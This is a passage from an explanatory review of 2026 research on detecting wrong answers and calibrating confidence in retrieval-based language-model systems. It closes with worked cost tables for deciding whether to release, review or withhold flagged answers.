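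Zhu and colleagues also used LUCID to decide which of Qwen2.5 7B's answers to send to a model with 235 billion parameters. Sending only the risky answers cost 35% to 52% as much as sending all of them, and kept 82% to 100% of the improvement in accuracy. At the same cost, choosing answers at random would have kept only about 35% to 52% of the improvement, so LUCID was clearly useful here.

### How evidence flows through the model

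Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, traced how a model gets from retrieved text passages to an answer. The graphs in their study map the model's own computation. Each node is a token at one layer, and each link shows how much one token contributed to another.

One study compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B on each of three question sets. In right answers, information flowed through longer chains of steps and the flow drew on many tokens, whereas in wrong answers it depended heavily on a few. Right answers also involved more activity in the middle layers, where the model usually combines information from different tokens, while wrong answers relied more on the early layers.

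These differences alone don't show what causes errors. Harder questions may produce both wrong answers and shallow flow, and in this part of the study the retrieved text may sometimes have lacked the necessary facts.

A detector trained on these maps was on average 11.53% more accurate than asking the same model whether its answer was correct. Half of the test answers were wrong, which is more than most systems would produce. If errors were rarer, a larger share of the detector's flags would be false alarms.

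The researchers also changed the flow directly, which is a better test of cause, on 667 questions whose passages mixed useful and distracting text. In the early layers, they strengthened attention within the question and halved attention to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the emerging answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%.

One question was which character a singer plays in the film *Country Strong*. The unmodified model stopped at the singer, Tim McGraw, but with the change it went on to the character, James Canter.

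The gain supports the idea that some errors arise because the model commits to the passages before it has interpreted the question. But Guo and colleagues appear to have used the same 667 questions to find the pattern and test the remedy, so the gain could be smaller on new questions. They also did not test the remedy on triples.

### Stated confidence and calibration error

The simplest confidence signal is a number that the model gives with its answer. Researchers check such numbers with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

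ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here n_k is the number of answers in group k and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, then gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

As with forecasts, a system can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

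Recent models can be badly overconfident on unfamiliar subjects. On *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual set of factual questions about different cultures, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when their stated confidence was above 90%. The calibration error was 34.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 39.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models may do better, but a developer shouldn't assume that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

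### Asking the model to suppose it was wrong

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust*, developed a method called Ca2KG for systems that retrieve from knowledge graphs. The model answers three times:

1. It answers the question from the retrieved facts.
2. It supposes that its answer was wrong because the facts were poor, selects the most relevant ones again and gives a new answer.
3. It supposes that its answer was wrong because it misused the facts, checks them again and gives a new answer.

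The model then merges answers that mean the same thing and scores each by how often it occurred. In the port example, two answers naming the port and one naming the river terminal would give the port a confidence of 67%.

Ren and colleagues describe the scores as causal effects and multiply each answer's average score by a term for its stability across the three prompts. But their instructions give an answer the same score under every prompt, so the stability term is always 1. The result is a vote share, which can only be 33%, 67% or 100%.

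The table gives results for GPT-3.5, with and without the two prompts that suppose an error.

| Question set | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Calibration error without | Calibration error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA, one hop | 86.5% | 87.6% | 0.134 | 0.067 |
| MetaQA, three hops | 81.7% | 89.6% | 0.172 | 0.055 |
| WebQSP, one hop | 75.2% | 76.9% | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| WebQSP, three hops | 79.1% | 81.9% | 0.213 | 0.108 |

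The extra prompts made confidence more accurate on every set, but the baseline was easy to beat. With only one answer, the vote share is always 100%, and the calibration errors in the "without" column are almost exactly what a system would get by claiming certainty every time. Ren and colleagues did not compare Ca2KG with asking the ordinary question three times, so the suppositions may not be the cause of the improvement.

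The paper's main comparison is with ordinary graph retrieval, which had accuracies of 3.1% to 55.4% and calibration errors of 0.433 to 0.908 with GPT-3.5. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first prompt, which tells the model to give its best answer even if the facts are weak and to use a strict format. On three-hop WebQSP questions, this prompt alone raised accuracy from 3.1% with ordinary retrieval to 79.1%. Some of the baseline results also look doubtful, because two baselines have identical results with Llama 3 on three of the four sets, which may be a copying mistake.

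Instructing the model to give a best answer also prevents the system from answering "unknown" when a decisive triple is missing, so the model may instead guess the same name three times.

### Comparing several lines of reasoning

Voting does not account for the reasons behind each answer. *GRAPHEVAL* (Revalor, Quer and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasoning instead. It builds graphs from the model's own explanations and uses no outside source. It is unrelated to the 2024 GraphEval, which checks the triples in an answer against a source text.

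The model explains its answer 20 times. GPT-4o splits each explanation into single facts and records which facts depend on which others, forming a graph. A program then measures how much these graphs differ in meaning and structure. If the average distance between them is D, the uncertainty is 1 − 1/(1 + D), so an average distance of 0.59 gives an uncertainty of 0.37.

The method can also choose an answer by taking the explanation that most resembles the others. In the paper's example, a laptop has 2% battery left, a charger is available and the user needs to keep working. Three of five explanations recommend lowering the screen brightness, for somewhat different or faulty reasons. The other two recommend plugging in the charger and closely agree on why. The graph method chooses plugging in the charger, even though lowering the brightness would win a vote.

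Revalor and colleagues tested three models on six question sets to see whether uncertainty was higher when an explanation was less faithful, meaning the model could reach its answer without all the stated steps. The correlation was negative, as expected, in 16 of 18 cases, but usually weak. The median for each model was between −0.13 and −0.19, and a correlation of −0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation. The strongest correlation, −0.54, came from DeepSeek R1 on a set of only 30 mathematics questions.

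Choosing an answer by graph lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, by as much as 9 points compared with voting, but DeepSeek R1 improved on five of the six sets. When only one method was right, the graph method's explanations were sound in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with 46.9% for voting.

Like other methods based on repeated sampling, both miss an error that the model repeats every time. When the researchers replaced all 20 explanations with near copies of one, agreement rose to about 0.9 out of 1, whether that explanation was right or wrong. If every explanation in the port example includes the claim that the port produces lithium salt, GRAPHEVAL will report low uncertainty. Also, only about 74% of the dependencies that GPT-4o recorded in the graphs were valid. A developer with a knowledge graph should also check the shared steps against it.

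### Confidence that changes with the evidence

When a model uses retrieval, it helps to know before it answers whether it has enough evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to estimate this using a method called SuffiCE. They gave a model the same question with different pieces of evidence and measured how often it answered correctly from each set. They then trained the model so that its probability of choosing "answer" over "seek more information" would match that success rate.

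On the port question, the model's confidence should fall when the triple (port, ships, lithium salt) is missing and rise when a further search finds it. Adding an irrelevant triple should not change it.

The tests used medical cases and questions about text passages, not knowledge graphs. On the text questions, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had a Brier score of 0.203 for its stated confidence and 0.092 after the training (lower is better). The correlation between changes in its confidence and changes in its success rate was 0.345 for stated confidence and 0.717 after training. Rescaling the untrained model's probabilities reduced the Brier score to 0.123, and this is a much easier first step for a developer who can read those probabilities.

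### Whether to answer, review or withhold

No detector described here is accurate enough to decide alone what users see. On Llama 2, Li and colleagues' full detector had a precision of 0.563 and a recall of 0.517. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 130 of them wrong, which is close to the error rate in that test:

- The detector catches about 67 wrong answers (130 × 0.517) and misses 63.
- It flags about 119 answers in total (67/0.563), so 52 of its flags fall on right answers.
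- Among the 881 answers it passes, 63 (about 7%) are wrong.

Whether to use the flags depends on how much harm errors do and how much work reviews take. Suppose a review always corrects an error and counts as a loss of 10 units, and withholding an answer counts as a loss of 20 units because the user has to look elsewhere. The table gives the total loss for three possible losses from a wrong answer.

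| Policy | Wrong answer costs 15 | Wrong answer costs 100 | Wrong answer costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 1,950 | 13,000 | 130,000 |
| Review flagged answers | 2,135 | 7,490 | 64,190 |
| Withhold flagged answers | 3,325 | 8,680 | 65,380 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Reviewing a flagged answer is worthwhile if the review costs less than 56% of what an error would cost, because 56% of flagged answers are wrong. Reviewing an unflagged answer is worthwhile only if the review costs less than about 7% of what an error would cost. If a wrong answer about the car maker's supplier would waste a minute of someone's time, the developer can release every answer without review. If it could lead a buyer to cancel a contract, people should review every answer, and the detector is useful mainly for deciding which to read first.

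Withholding flagged answers becomes more attractive when reviewers make mistakes. If they correct only 80% of the errors they see, review costs about 8,830 units in the middle column, slightly more than withholding.

If each answer has a calibrated probability of error, p, the developer can decide separately whether to release, review or withhold it. Releasing it has an expected cost of p times the cost of an error, which the developer compares with the costs of review and withholding. If an error costs 100 units and a review costs 10, any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing. Ca2KG's three confidence levels are too coarse for this, since only unanimous answers could qualify for release. Forecasts need extra care because models often give poor probabilities even when they have good evidence.

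Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, point out that when the number of reviews is fixed, the number of correct items in the review queue limits how many more errors a better detector can catch. With 119 reviews, a perfect detector would catch 52 more errors than this one and still miss 11.

They also show that the riskiest item isn't always the best one to review. Suppose one link has a 60% chance of being wrong, and any error affects both its company and its relation. Another has a 40% chance of naming the wrong company and is otherwise correct. A reviewer who corrects only company names can't fully repair the first link but has a 40% chance of repairing the second. In tests on graphs built from many documents, planning for complete repairs left 3.98 to 4.74 percentage points fewer errors than ranking shared entities by their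 risk and number of links.

The figures also change with the model. On Qwen2.5 7B, which got about 6% of answers wrong, Li and colleagues' detector had a precision of 0.397 and a recall of 0.548. At those rates, it would catch about 33 of the 60 errors in 1,000 answers and wrongly flag about 50 right answers. A developer should measure both rates on a labelled sample of their own system's answers before setting a threshold, and measure them again after changing the model or the retrieval method.
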